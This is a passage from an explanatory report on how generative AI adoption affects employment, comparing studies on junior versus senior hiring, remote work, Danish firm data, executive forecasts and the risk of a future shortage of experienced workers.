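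Firms did become more selective about experienced software engineers. New recruits had about 1.3 more years of potential experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Recruits were therefore more senior, but the number of senior engineers did not rise. Total technical headcount did not change detectably in the first year either, because hiring a few fewer people per quarter makes little difference to firms with about 8,000 employees on average.

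### Germany

A German indicator suggests a similar shift, though the cause is less certain. The ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) tracks employment by AI exposure and reports that fewer people at the start of their careers are working in highly exposed occupations, while total employment is stable. Clemens Fuest, the institute's president, said that "those starting out in working life are the first to feel the change".

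Other German researchers are not convinced that AI is responsible. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites work by Arntz, Dinelli and Schlenker on employees aged 20 to 29. After allowing for remote work and the recession, Arntz and colleagues found a negative link between AI exposure and employment, but it was too weak to distinguish from chance. They consider the recession the main cause. heise online's *Federal Government* reports that the German government takes a similar view of the market for IT beginners.

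### Did demand for senior staff fall as well?

A decline in junior hiring is a shift towards senior staff only if demand for senior staff holds up better. In *Looking for the Ladder*, the Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that it did not. They analysed 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior posts peaked in spring 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released, and then fell roughly in parallel. Junior advertisements levelled off sooner.

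Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates, which the US Federal Reserve began to raise in March 2022. They regard information, finance and professional services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs, and these industries employ about 38% of workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed.

Two tests count against this explanation. *You're (not) Hired*, the US Census Bureau paper, reports that industries with high AI exposure are not particularly sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that juniors at firms that adopted AI respond differently to such changes from juniors elsewhere. But Raymond and Dillon estimate that a general contraction in these occupations, separate from Copilot, explains at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

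Iscenko and Curto Millet also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a loss of junior jobs. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and employers hire nobody for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter even though nobody is dismissed. The older groups stay the same size because younger workers move up into them.

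A firm that stops hiring but keeps promoting can also lose juniors and gain seniors, which is the pattern in the 41-country study. But a hiring freeze would not make the firm larger, so this explanation would fail if the firms that adopted AI really did grow.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that demand for junior and senior staff fell together. According to *A snapshot of entry level hiring in the UK*, published by the British government, the hiring rate in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier, and entry-level hiring had fallen at a similar rate to other hiring. Some of the steepest declines were in roles where AI had become more capable, but these declines affected all levels of seniority. Rost and Stephany also cite an International Monetary Fund paper by Ando and colleagues (2026) on 110 economies. After ChatGPT's release, job advertisements declined in occupations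 exposed to AI relative to others, but not significantly more for junior than for senior posts.

Software is an exception that such broad averages can hide. Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used American job advertisements from Lightcast, which also supplied Iscenko and Curto Millet's data. After ChatGPT's release, vacancies for junior software developers fell by 14 to 15% relative to those for senior developers. This relative decline was smaller in related technical occupations, and there was none in mechanical engineering. This fits Raymond and Dillon's finding that Copilot reduced junior hiring only in jobs with a lot of coding.

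### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is too early to blame AI for the decline in junior hiring, and that remote work played a sizable part. They analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell sharply from late 2022, to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level.

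The difficulty is that the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly the ones people can do from home. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for AI exposure and remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, an essay about the study, compares this to the correlation between the heights of parents and their children.

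Lambert and Schindler first measured the effects of AI exposure and remote work separately. The junior share of hires fell by an extra 1.34 points for every standard deviation of AI exposure (roughly the distance from an average occupation to one in the top sixth). The figure for remote work was 1.69 points. They then put both into the same regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the other constant. The remote-work effect fell only to 1.42 points, but the AI effect dropped to 0.41. Estimates within firms showed the same pattern.

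A regression can separate the influence of remote work from that of AI because some occupations rank higher on one than on the other. Junior hiring fell more in jobs like lawyer, which rank higher for remote work, than in jobs like receptionist, which rank higher for AI.

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because a beginner is partly an investment. In Lambert and Schindler's model, a junior's value to the firm is:

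(yearly surplus + promotion rate × value of a senior) ÷ (discount rate + promotion rate + leaving rate)

The surplus is what the junior produces, minus pay and the cost of supervision. Suppose the surplus is $5,000 a year, a senior is worth $100,000 to the firm, 25% of juniors become seniors each year, 20% leave and the discount rate is 5%. The junior is then worth $60,000. If juniors learn more slowly when they work from home, so that only 20% become seniors each year, and extra supervision uses up the $5,000, the value drops to about $44,000. The firm then has good reason to hire fewer juniors, even if it has never used AI.

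Lambert and Schindler also compared employers that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 with similar employers that had not. At those that had, the junior share of hires and the share of job advertisements asking for three years' experience or less later fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points relative to the others. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have also linked graduates' difficulties more closely to remote work than to AI.

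The comparison is not quite even, though, because the remote-work score counts what employers offered in their advertisements, while the AI score rates what the technology could do in principle. A regression tends to attribute more of an effect to whichever measure better reflects what firms are doing. Lambert and Schindler concluded from simulations that random errors in the AI score would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. But the gap between what AI can do and what firms use it for is unlikely to be random.

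Remote work and AI adoption may also be connected. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) examines whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic were more likely to adopt generative AI later. If they were, some of the apparent effect of remote work may be due to AI, and studies of AI adopters may attribute effects of remote work to AI.

Remote work is a serious alternative explanation for the results of studies based on exposure, including the American payroll study and Klein Teeselink's British one. It is a weaker explanation for the results of Raymond and Dillon's study, because firms had settled into remote work well before 2023, and it can't easily explain why hiring slowed first at the firms with earlier contract reviews. The 41-country study falls in between. If parent companies that adopt AI also allow more remote work in their foreign offices, that could lower the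 junior share there, unless the instrument is unrelated to remote work. Lambert and Schindler themselves say their results do not rule out strong effects of AI.

### Unemployment among recent graduates

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates relative to other people in the United States, according to Rost and Stephany's summary. Such an increase would be expected if AI were closing off junior jobs across the economy.

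This result doesn't contradict a shift at adopting firms, because a graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a café instead is not unemployed. But if that had become common, a larger share of graduates would be in jobs that don't require a degree. *Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), an American think tank, reports that this share has risen only slightly in three years.

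The unadjusted figures do look worse than before. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2025) gave unemployment rates of 4.8% for recent graduates and 4.0% for all workers. By June 2026 the rates were 5.7% and 4.1%, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), so the gap had doubled from 0.8 to 1.6 points. Both pairs of figures come from the New York Fed, and the graduates are aged 22 to 27. The figures show that graduates are having a harder time, but they don't show the cause.

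The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) reports that young people, especially graduates, have lost ground across the organisation's mostly rich member countries. It concludes that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible, because the trend began before ChatGPT and similar models were widely used. AI could still have made the trend worse.

### Four ways AI could reduce demand for juniors

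Rost and Stephany describe four mechanisms that could make firms want fewer juniors.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Higher junior productivity | AI helps beginners most, so a firm needs fewer of them for the same output | Fewer juniors, whether their tasks are simple or complex |
| Task substitution | AI does the simple work that firms used to give beginners | Fewer juniors, mainly where tasks are simple |
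| Seniorisation | Firms keep entry-level posts but expect skills that used to come with experience | More demand for beginners who already have such skills |
| Senior–AI complementarity | Experienced staff delegate to AI instead of to juniors | More seniors, and more human checking of complex work |

In the 41-country study, Chandar and Klein Teeselink found that senior employment grew in exposed occupations, as complementarity predicts. There would be no particular reason to expect that growth if AI only made juniors more productive or took over their tasks, which are the first two mechanisms in the table.

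Their design can't tell higher junior productivity from task substitution, because either one reduces junior employment in exposed occupations. In their model both would appear as a negative junior task effect. (The model's own "productivity effect" is something else, the growth of the whole firm.)

Seniorisation is the most awkward possibility. If a firm rewrites a junior analyst's post to require three years' experience and gives it a higher grade, the data show one fewer junior and one more senior, although the firm has the same number of analysts doing much the same work. Researchers could not distinguish this from complementarity using employment counts alone, but they might be able to by comparing the text of job advertisements over time.

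Some evidence suggests that employers are rewriting junior posts. Westby and colleagues found that software employers were mainly asking for more experience under the same job titles. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by the consultancy PwC of skills new to entry-level job advertisements. In the occupations most exposed to AI, 52% of these new skills were traditionally associated with experienced workers, compared with 7% in the least exposed.

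Hosseini and Lichtinger's evidence favours task substitution instead. At firms that adopted AI, tasks that AI can do became less common in junior job advertisements after 2023, but typical senior tasks did not become more common in them. Raymond and Dillon's results also fit substitution better than a general rise in junior productivity, because junior hiring fell only where the work was mostly coding.

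Rost and Stephany tested substitution directly by surveying managers at 1,435 German firms in mid-2026. Each manager was asked to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some read that the work consisted of standardised tasks, such as data maintenance, and others that it consisted of tasks requiring judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. Both descriptions presented the work as typical for entry-level staff. Managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was about 3.2 for standardised tasks and 0.54 points lower for tasks requiring judgement. So at least in a hypothetical case, managers consider the task as well as the level of the post.

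The survey gives less support to complementarity. Of the managers surveyed, 31% expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners over the next two years, and 25% expected it to reduce their hiring of experienced workers. Only 10% expected to hire more experienced workers, and well over half expected no effect on either group. These managers expect a relative shift towards experienced workers, but not the senior growth found in the 41-country study.

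### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What identifies the effect of AI | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-country study | Adoption, from job advertisements | Employment by job level | Seniors up 6.7%, juniors down 3% |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Adoption, from advertisements for AI integrators | Employment by job level | Juniors down 9%, senior trend unchanged |
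| Raymond and Dillon | Adoption, from licence records | Hiring by job level | Junior software engineers down 40%, experienced ones unchanged |
| Westby and colleagues | ChatGPT's release, in software | Vacancies by job level | Juniors down 14–15% relative to seniors |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | Exposure | Vacancies by job level | Juniors and seniors down in parallel |
| Lambert and Schindler | Exposure, alongside remote work | Junior share of hires | Small AI effect, often indistinguishable from zero |

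All three adoption studies in the table find a shift away from juniors. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish research, which used surveys of AI use, is an important exception. According to Iscenko and Curto Millet's description of it, employment of early-career workers fell in Denmark too, but not because of AI. The Danish study covers only about the first two years after ChatGPT's release, so it may have ended too soon to detect slower changes.

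Exposure scores can miss an effect because they usually stay fixed while jobs change. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million American job advertisements from 2021 to mid-2025. From late 2023, employers were advertising less work that AI could do. Just over half of this decline came from changes in which jobs employers advertised, and about 39% from changes in the tasks they listed for the same kinds of job. A study that gives accountants the same score in 2021 and 2025 can't detect these changes in tasks.

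Vacancies and employment can also change differently. One advertisement for a graduate scheme may fill 50 places, so a company can halve its intake without placing fewer advertisements. Employment reflects the smaller intake, but it also depends on how many people leave or are promoted. Some studies define juniors by job level and others by age, so they follow slightly different groups.

The most serious problem is that adopters may already have been on a different path. Raymond and Dillon illustrated this by making the usual comparison between adopters and non-adopters in their own data. After ChatGPT's release, technical hiring at firms that bought Copilot fell by 10.1% relative to firms that never did, yet their technical headcount was 6.7% higher. Neither figure shows AI's effect on employment, because the adopters had hired unusually fast in 2021. Their hiring later returned to normal,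 but they kept the extra staff.

The 41-country study also found a 6.7% rise in senior employment. The match is a coincidence, but the example shows that a past hiring boom can produce a difference of that size without AI. Chandar and Klein Teeselink use foreign affiliates and an instrument to try to remove such differences, and their estimate of senior growth is only as reliable as that correction.

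## Is AI eliminating jobs overall?

The 41-country study can't show whether AI is eliminating jobs overall, because it compares firms with other firms. Better evidence on the whole economy comes from Denmark and the United States, where researchers have not shown that AI has reduced total employment. Danish firms that adopted AI early have since fallen behind other firms in hiring, but so far they employ too few people to affect the national figures.

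### Three readings of the evidence

Most coverage of the 41-country study presented it as showing that AI adds jobs. Business Standard ran Bloomberg's story under a headline about AI "driving hiring", and King's College London announced that the study had found an increase in employment. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view from different evidence. In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, they estimate that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but they also expect about 11 million workers to need a new occupation.

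Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, but the same share of the US workforce would be roughly five million. The promotions don't offset those losses, because a promotion adds a job only if the employer also fills the old post. The 3% also leaves out graduates who have never been hired, since they had no job to lose.

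The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, are mainly concerned about beginners. In November 2026 they published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which bases its argument on US employment trends and job advertisements. Its subtitle on the Burning Glass Institute's *All Research* page describes AI as "narrowing the first rung of office careers". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went much further in 2025, predicting that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

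Danish researchers have mostly argued that the total number of jobs is not very informative while the make-up of work is changing. Denmark's central bank, Danmarks Nationalbank, takes this view in *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). It finds no marked change in overall employment yet, but says adjustment has begun at firms that adopted generative AI early. The paper came out five days before the 41-country study, but it fits that study better than the headlines do, since Chandar and Klein Teeselink's firmest result is about the mix of staff.

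### Why growth at adopters isn't growth in the economy

If firms using AI employ 16% of all workers, roughly the adopters' share in Hosseini and Lichtinger's American sample, and grow by 5%, they add 0.8 jobs for every 100 in the economy. A 1% decline at all other firms would cancel that gain. A researcher comparing the two groups would still find that adopters had grown 6 percentage points more than the others, and a journalist could truthfully report that companies using AI were adding jobs.

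Whether other firms shrink depends on where the adopters' new business comes from. If AI makes products cheaper and people buy more of them, employment in a whole industry can grow. But adopters may take business from rivals, as in the earlier example of ten jobs that moved with a contract. Better methods for separating cause from correlation don't remove this problem, because even an experiment that gave AI to randomly chosen firms would only measure how those firms did relative to the rest.

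Expanding firms also tend to adopt AI first, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot. Chandar and Klein Teeselink looked at foreign affiliates for this reason.

Job losses at individual firms don't necessarily mean a loss across the economy either. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) found that firms were replacing labour with AI at a cost 20 to 25 times lower. It cautioned that total demand for labour could still rise, for example if demand for people to deploy and maintain AI systems grew faster than AI replaced other labour.

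Layoff counts leave out people whom firms would have hired but didn't, and nobody can identify those people. Some may be unemployed, while others may have taken different jobs or stayed at university.

Unemployment figures can also miss some of them. Brookings cites Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025), who found that US unemployment had risen less among workers in occupations more exposed to AI. But US statisticians assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so that comparison leaves out graduates who have never had a job.

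### Early adopters in Denmark

Bonin and colleagues at the Danish central bank set out to follow firms that had started using AI early, because employment adjusts slowly and recent adopters would have had little time to change. By 2025, AI was also so common that firms without it were no longer a credible comparison group.

Statistics Denmark surveys firms about their use of technology. It kept asking about AI when the European Union's statistical office dropped those questions in 2022, so the three economists could identify firms that first used AI in 2023. They matched the survey answers to a monthly register of every wage payment in Denmark.

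The adopters were larger than other firms and employed more people in exposed occupations. The economists therefore used data from 2021 and 2022 to estimate each adopter's growth trend, then measured how far it later departed from that trend. They did the same for firms in the same industry that reported no AI use. Adopters fell further below their trends than non-adopters did, by 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025.

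The entire gap comes from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended up about 15% below their earlier trends, while larger adopters stayed on theirs. A firm can fall that far below its trend while its headcount barely changes. For example, a firm with 40 employees that had been growing by 5% a year would have reached about 46 after three years. If it ended up 15% below that, it would have 39.

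Adopters fell behind because they hired less, not because employees left faster. The number of employees with less than two years at an adopter fell to about 24% below trend, and the average age of the workforce rose. Employment in exposed occupations was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, and young university graduates saw a sharper fall than other workers. Adoption did not affect wages.

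The fastest-growing small firms that adopted AI grew about as fast as the fastest-growing small firms without it. Adopters fell behind among small firms with middling or weak growth. This may be because a firm with plenty of orders uses AI to do more work, while a firm with few orders uses it to avoid replacing people who leave. The data don't show how the firms used any time AI saved.

Bonin and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap, since the same business strategy may lead a firm both to buy AI and to hold back on hiring. Their starting point is another weakness, because if adopters were growing unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, as Raymond and Dillon's Copilot buyers were, they would have fallen behind that pace even without AI. Adopters and non-adopters both stayed close to their paths before 2023, but this is weak reassurance because the economists drew the paths from those same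 years. But a return to normal growth can't easily explain why exposed occupations fell so much further behind than others, unless firms had over-hired specifically in those occupations.

The Danish tabloid B.T. was more confident about the cause in the headline of its *Analyse* (2026), which translates as "AI makes Danish companies hire fewer". But Signe Krogstrup, one of the central bank's governors, would not call the results a sign that AI had begun to take jobs in Denmark, according to Myllerup's *Nationalbanken* (2026) in the business newspaper Børsen. She did see them as a concrete sign that firms were adapting to AI.

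### From Danish firms to the Danish economy

The central bank found no clear evidence that AI had affected total employment in Denmark. Krogstrup suggested that people who might have joined the adopters had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). This may be right, but stable total employment is only weak evidence for it. If small adopters employed 3% of all Danish workers, a 15% shortfall would amount to less than half a percent of total employment. A shortfall that small might not be noticeable in the national figures even if none of those people had found other jobs.

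Danish industries with high AI exposure lost employment relative to other industries. Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of this difference to AI adoption. The rest arose because exposed industries contain more firms that were falling behind whether or not they used AI.

The other three quarters could still include some effects of AI that would not count as adoption. Firms without AI may be losing customers to firms that have it, or they may be putting off hiring until they know what the technology can do, as Klein Teeselink suggested for Britain.

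Denmark may also be seeing these changes sooner than other countries. In *Prompting Change*, a presentation of an earlier version of their study, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) put the share of Danish firms using AI at 41%, the highest in the European Union and twice the EU average. Krogstrup did not rule out a later fall in total employment, though AI could also create new businesses and jobs.

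### Does firm size reconcile the two studies?

Firm size explains much of the difference between the results of the Danish study and those of the 41-country study, which covers affiliates of multinationals. Any change at large Danish firms that adopted AI was too small to distinguish from zero, which is compatible with the modest growth that Chandar and Klein Teeselink's evidence suggests.

Large firms may respond differently because they can move staff between jobs. A company with 2,000 employees can find another post for an analyst whose work AI has taken over, or for the graduate it would have hired to help that analyst, while a company with 20 employees may have no other post to offer. Large Danish firms that adopted AI shifted employment from exposed to less exposed occupations while keeping their total headcount on trend.

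The two studies are harder to reconcile on that shift. In the 41-country study, computing and mathematical roles grew at the adopters and senior staff moved towards exposed occupations. The results are compatible if large Danish firms lost more juniors from these occupations than they gained seniors. Bonin and colleagues found that younger graduates were hit harder, but that finding covers adopters of all sizes together.

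How each study identifies adopters could also explain some of the difference. The Danish survey includes adopters that have stopped recruiting. The 41-country study identifies adopters from job advertisements, which miss those companies, so its sample may lean more towards growing ones.

Comparing small affiliates with large ones would test this directly. If small affiliates grow after adopting AI, the parent's money and customers are probably protecting jobs. If they fall behind like independent firms of the same size, multinationals could be losing jobs at their smaller affiliates even though their overall average doesn't show it.

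### The Danish study that found almost no effect

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used Danish data and found no effect on employment. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered their survey, which covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours.

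Workers who used chatbots earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar workers who didn't. The estimates centred on zero and ruled out average effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. This held even for daily users. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from others in employment, hiring or departures, including among early-career workers. Early-career employment had declined in occupations exposed to AI, as in the United States, but the workplaces that had adopted chatbots did not drive the decline.

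| | Bonin and colleagues | Humlum and Vestergaard |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 | Workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots |
| Workers covered | All occupations | 11 highly exposed occupations |
| Data run to | Late 2025 | December 2024 |
| Employment at adopters | 11% further below trend than at non-adopters | No detectable difference |

Humlum and Vestergaard's data stop a year before Bonin and colleagues' data, but that alone doesn't explain why their findings differ. The gap that Bonin and colleagues found had already reached about 6% after two years, and Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates should have been precise enough to detect it.

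Differences in who counts as an adopter probably matter more. Some of the workplaces that encouraged chatbots by late 2024 may have started only that year, whereas the central bank's adopters all started in 2023. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison group also included AI users. About 40% of workers had used a chatbot at work even where their workplace neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training. Some firms that told Statistics Denmark they did not use AI may have had such workers too, so chatbot use in the comparison group can't account for the whole disagreement. The studies also used different methods, and the central bank's result depends heavily on the growth paths it projected from 2021 and 2022.

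Humlum and Vestergaard did find that the work itself changed. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output. 85% of users spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. If an accountant saves an hour on a report and spends it advising a client, the firm gets more work done but has no fewer accountants.

### What executives report and expect

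*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, more than 90% of the executives said it had not affected employment at their firm in the previous three years.

Brookings warns that companies' statements about AI may exaggerate its role, because a chief executive would rather credit AI for a hiring freeze than admit to overhiring. Such exaggeration would make the 90% more striking. But executives could also overlook AI's effect on hiring if it kept them from ever thinking to open new positions.

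These executives expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over the next three years, which would be about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. They also expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and productivity, meaning sales per employee, by 1.4%. These forecasts are consistent, because a firm that sells 0.8% more while each employee produces 1.4% more needs about 0.6% fewer employees. For AI to add jobs at these firms, sales would have to grow faster than productivity.

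Executives at large firms expected bigger job cuts than those at small firms. The reverse has happened so far in Denmark, where only small firms that adopted AI fell behind. Either large firms are slower to adjust, or their executives are wrong about what the firms will do. The researchers asked American employees the same questions, and the employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

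Adding up executives' forecasts doesn't produce a forecast for the economy, because the total leaves out companies that don't exist yet, and several executives may each expect to win the same customers.

### The missing white-collar jobs in the United States

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, down about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

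The 1.5 million is therefore the gap between actual employment and a projection, so it depends on the growth rate the projection assumes. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, for instance because the working-age population was growing more slowly, there would be no gap. The 700,000 is an actual decline, but it too could have causes other than AI. The researchers cautioned that AI may not explain the whole gap, and named higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other likely contributors. Irwin and Brown did not estimate AI's share.

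In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share in the economy as a whole hardly changed. This is consistent with a loss of junior openings where firms use AI, but those industries may also be the ones that over-hired during the pandemic or allow the most remote work.

The public radio network NPR discussed the report under the headline *AI is making it hard for young people to find work* (Martin, 2026), which omits the researchers' other explanations. RAISE US also has a stake in the subject. It has more than $500 million to spend on training and similar programmes, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). Because RAISE US was founded to help workers through a disruption,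 it has some reason to emphasise that disruption, though its backers have reasons to play it down.

The latest national figures don't look like mass job loss. Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026) reported that forecasters expected US unemployment to hold at 4.1% in November. But more than a quarter of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least six months, the highest share since 2021. Unemployment can stay low when employers lay off few people and hire few, but people without jobs then struggle to find one. This affects beginners most because they all start without a job.

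Demand for workers may now be recovering in some of the fields where AI is supposed to be reducing it. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that finance and professional services led a rise in openings in October. Openings reached 4.6% of all jobs, filled and unfilled, up from 4% in December 2025. But hiring did not rise with openings, and a vacancy helps a graduate only if the employer fills it and is willing to take a beginner.

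AI might also affect pay before it affects the number of jobs. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations and found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth fell 6.7% in the occupations where people used AI most. The drop was largest among service workers and other low earners. Their pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so part of the drop may be a return to normal. Neither Danish study found an effect on wages.

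### Why AI hasn't removed more jobs

Economists' most common explanation is that AI takes over tasks, and most jobs combine many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* illustrates this with radiology. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five or ten years. Radiologists now use AI widely, and US regulators have cleared more than 500 imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply.

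A radiologist has to read the scan, compare it with the patient's history, decide how urgent the problem is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. Garicano, Li and Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that many tasks have to be done together like this, so automating one of them doesn't eliminate the job. If the automated task becomes cheaper, demand for the whole service may grow. An ageing population has also increased demand for scans, so radiologists' good prospects aren't due to AI alone.

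This argument explains why Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment doesn't follow from AI's test performance, but the forecast could still be right, since future systems may handle whole bundles of tasks. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) described three scenarios Anthropic drew up for the US job market, published the day after the 41-country study. These scenarios depend on assumptions about how capable AI becomes and how quickly firms use it, so today's employment figures can't confirm or refute them.

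Brookings notes that earlier technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data, because businesses first had to reorganise around them. Since ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations in the United States has changed at about the same pace as it did after commercial computers arrived in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s.

Bundling also protects experienced workers better than beginners, because junior jobs often consist of tasks that are easy to separate from other work, such as summarising documents or fixing simple bugs.

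## Could fewer junior jobs lead to a shortage of experienced workers?

A shortage could develop if firms train fewer beginners for decades, but there is no direct evidence of one yet. The published figures from the 41-country study give the number of people in junior and senior posts, but not how many juniors become seniors. Economists have therefore used models, in which automating junior work can make an economy poorer or richer in the long run, depending mainly on how much money it saves. In experiments, people who let AI do a task for them tend to learn less from it, but people who use AI to understand the task may learn as much as they would have without AI.

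### The pipeline argument

Klein Teeselink put the case for a future shortage in Singh's interview of May 2026. The 41-country paper came out four months later, so the argument rests on earlier findings about exposed firms and occupations. It has four steps:

1. Beginners do tedious work for low pay and gain expertise by doing it.
2. As their expertise grows, so does their pay, and they become the next experts.
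3. If AI does the tedious work, firms no longer need beginners for it, and "that pipeline dries up".
4. Years later there are too few experts, including people who know enough to direct AI and check its output.

Klein Teeselink, for example, no longer writes code but tells an AI tool what to write and checks the result, so may not need a research assistant to do the coding. People can learn to check code by writing a lot of it, and a graduate who never gets the assistant's job may miss that chance.

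A firm that expects to need experts in ten years has a reason to keep training beginners, but a rival may hire them once they are skilled. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, explains in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that Gary Becker identified this problem long before AI. Firms spend too little on skills that are useful elsewhere because other firms can take the benefit. Routine work used to solve this by covering the cost of training while beginners learned. A law firm, for example, could bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews.

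Suppose a trainee accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year in pay and $20,000 in a senior colleague's time, and does routine work worth $80,000. The firm breaks even, so it loses nothing if the trainee leaves after qualifying. If AI does half of that routine work instead, the firm loses $40,000 a year on each trainee, or $120,000 over three years. It can earn that back only by paying the accountant less than they are worth once qualified, but a rival that trained nobody can offer the full amount, so each firm would rather hire from the others than train. The trainee could cover the loss by accepting $20,000 a year, but few people can live on that, and banks rarely lend against skills because they cannot repossess them.

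AI can also make training more worthwhile. Garicano and Luis Rayo, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, model both effects in *Training in the Age of AI*. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes them in terms of a floor and a ceiling. AI raises the floor because a trainee has to know more before producing anything that AI can't. It raises the ceiling if a fully trained person produces more with AI than without it. Garicano and Rayo find that training is certain to stay at least as profitable as it was before AI if the ceiling is more than about 2.72 times the floor.

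That number is the mathematical constant e, which comes from a simplified version of the bargain. A senior who teaches everything at once gets nothing back, because the trainee can leave the next day, while a senior who teaches too slowly waits years for useful work. Suppose a full expert produces V a year, training lasts T years, and both sides discount the future at a rate r. A trainee who works only for the training will stay if output at the start is no higher than V × e^(−rT). The senior's total gain is then T × V × e^(−rT), which is largest when T = 1/r. The trainee then starts at V/e, or about 37% of an expert's output, and AI that can do less than this doesn't disturb the arrangement.

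For example, if a lawyer who knows just enough to outperform AI brings in $100,000 a year and a fully trained one brings in $300,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe. If better AI raises the first figure to $150,000 and the second only to $360,000, the ratio drops to 2.4. The firm then has less to teach and trains people for a shorter time, and further advances in AI could end the career.

### How large could the shortage be?

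The 41-country figures allow a rough calculation. If the number of people entering junior jobs fell permanently by 3% and demand for seniors rose permanently by 6.7%, firms would eventually have 97 seniors for every 106.7 they wanted, a shortfall of about 9%.

If people spend ten years as juniors and 30 as seniors, a cut in junior hiring doesn't affect the number of seniors for the first decade. After that, each group that retires is replaced by a slightly smaller one, and the full effect arrives 40 years after the cut.

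| Years after the change | Seniors available | Seniors wanted | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 106.7 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 106.7 | 6.3% |
| 25 | 98.5 | 106.7 | 7.7% |
| 40 | 97 | 106.7 | 9.1% |

Most of the shortfall comes from higher demand for experienced workers, and would exist even if firms hired as many beginners as before. But the 6.7% figure measures senior employment, so the firms in the study already employ these workers. If they hired them from other firms, the economy as a whole can't do the same. If they promoted their own juniors, those promotions may account for part of the 3% fall in junior employment.

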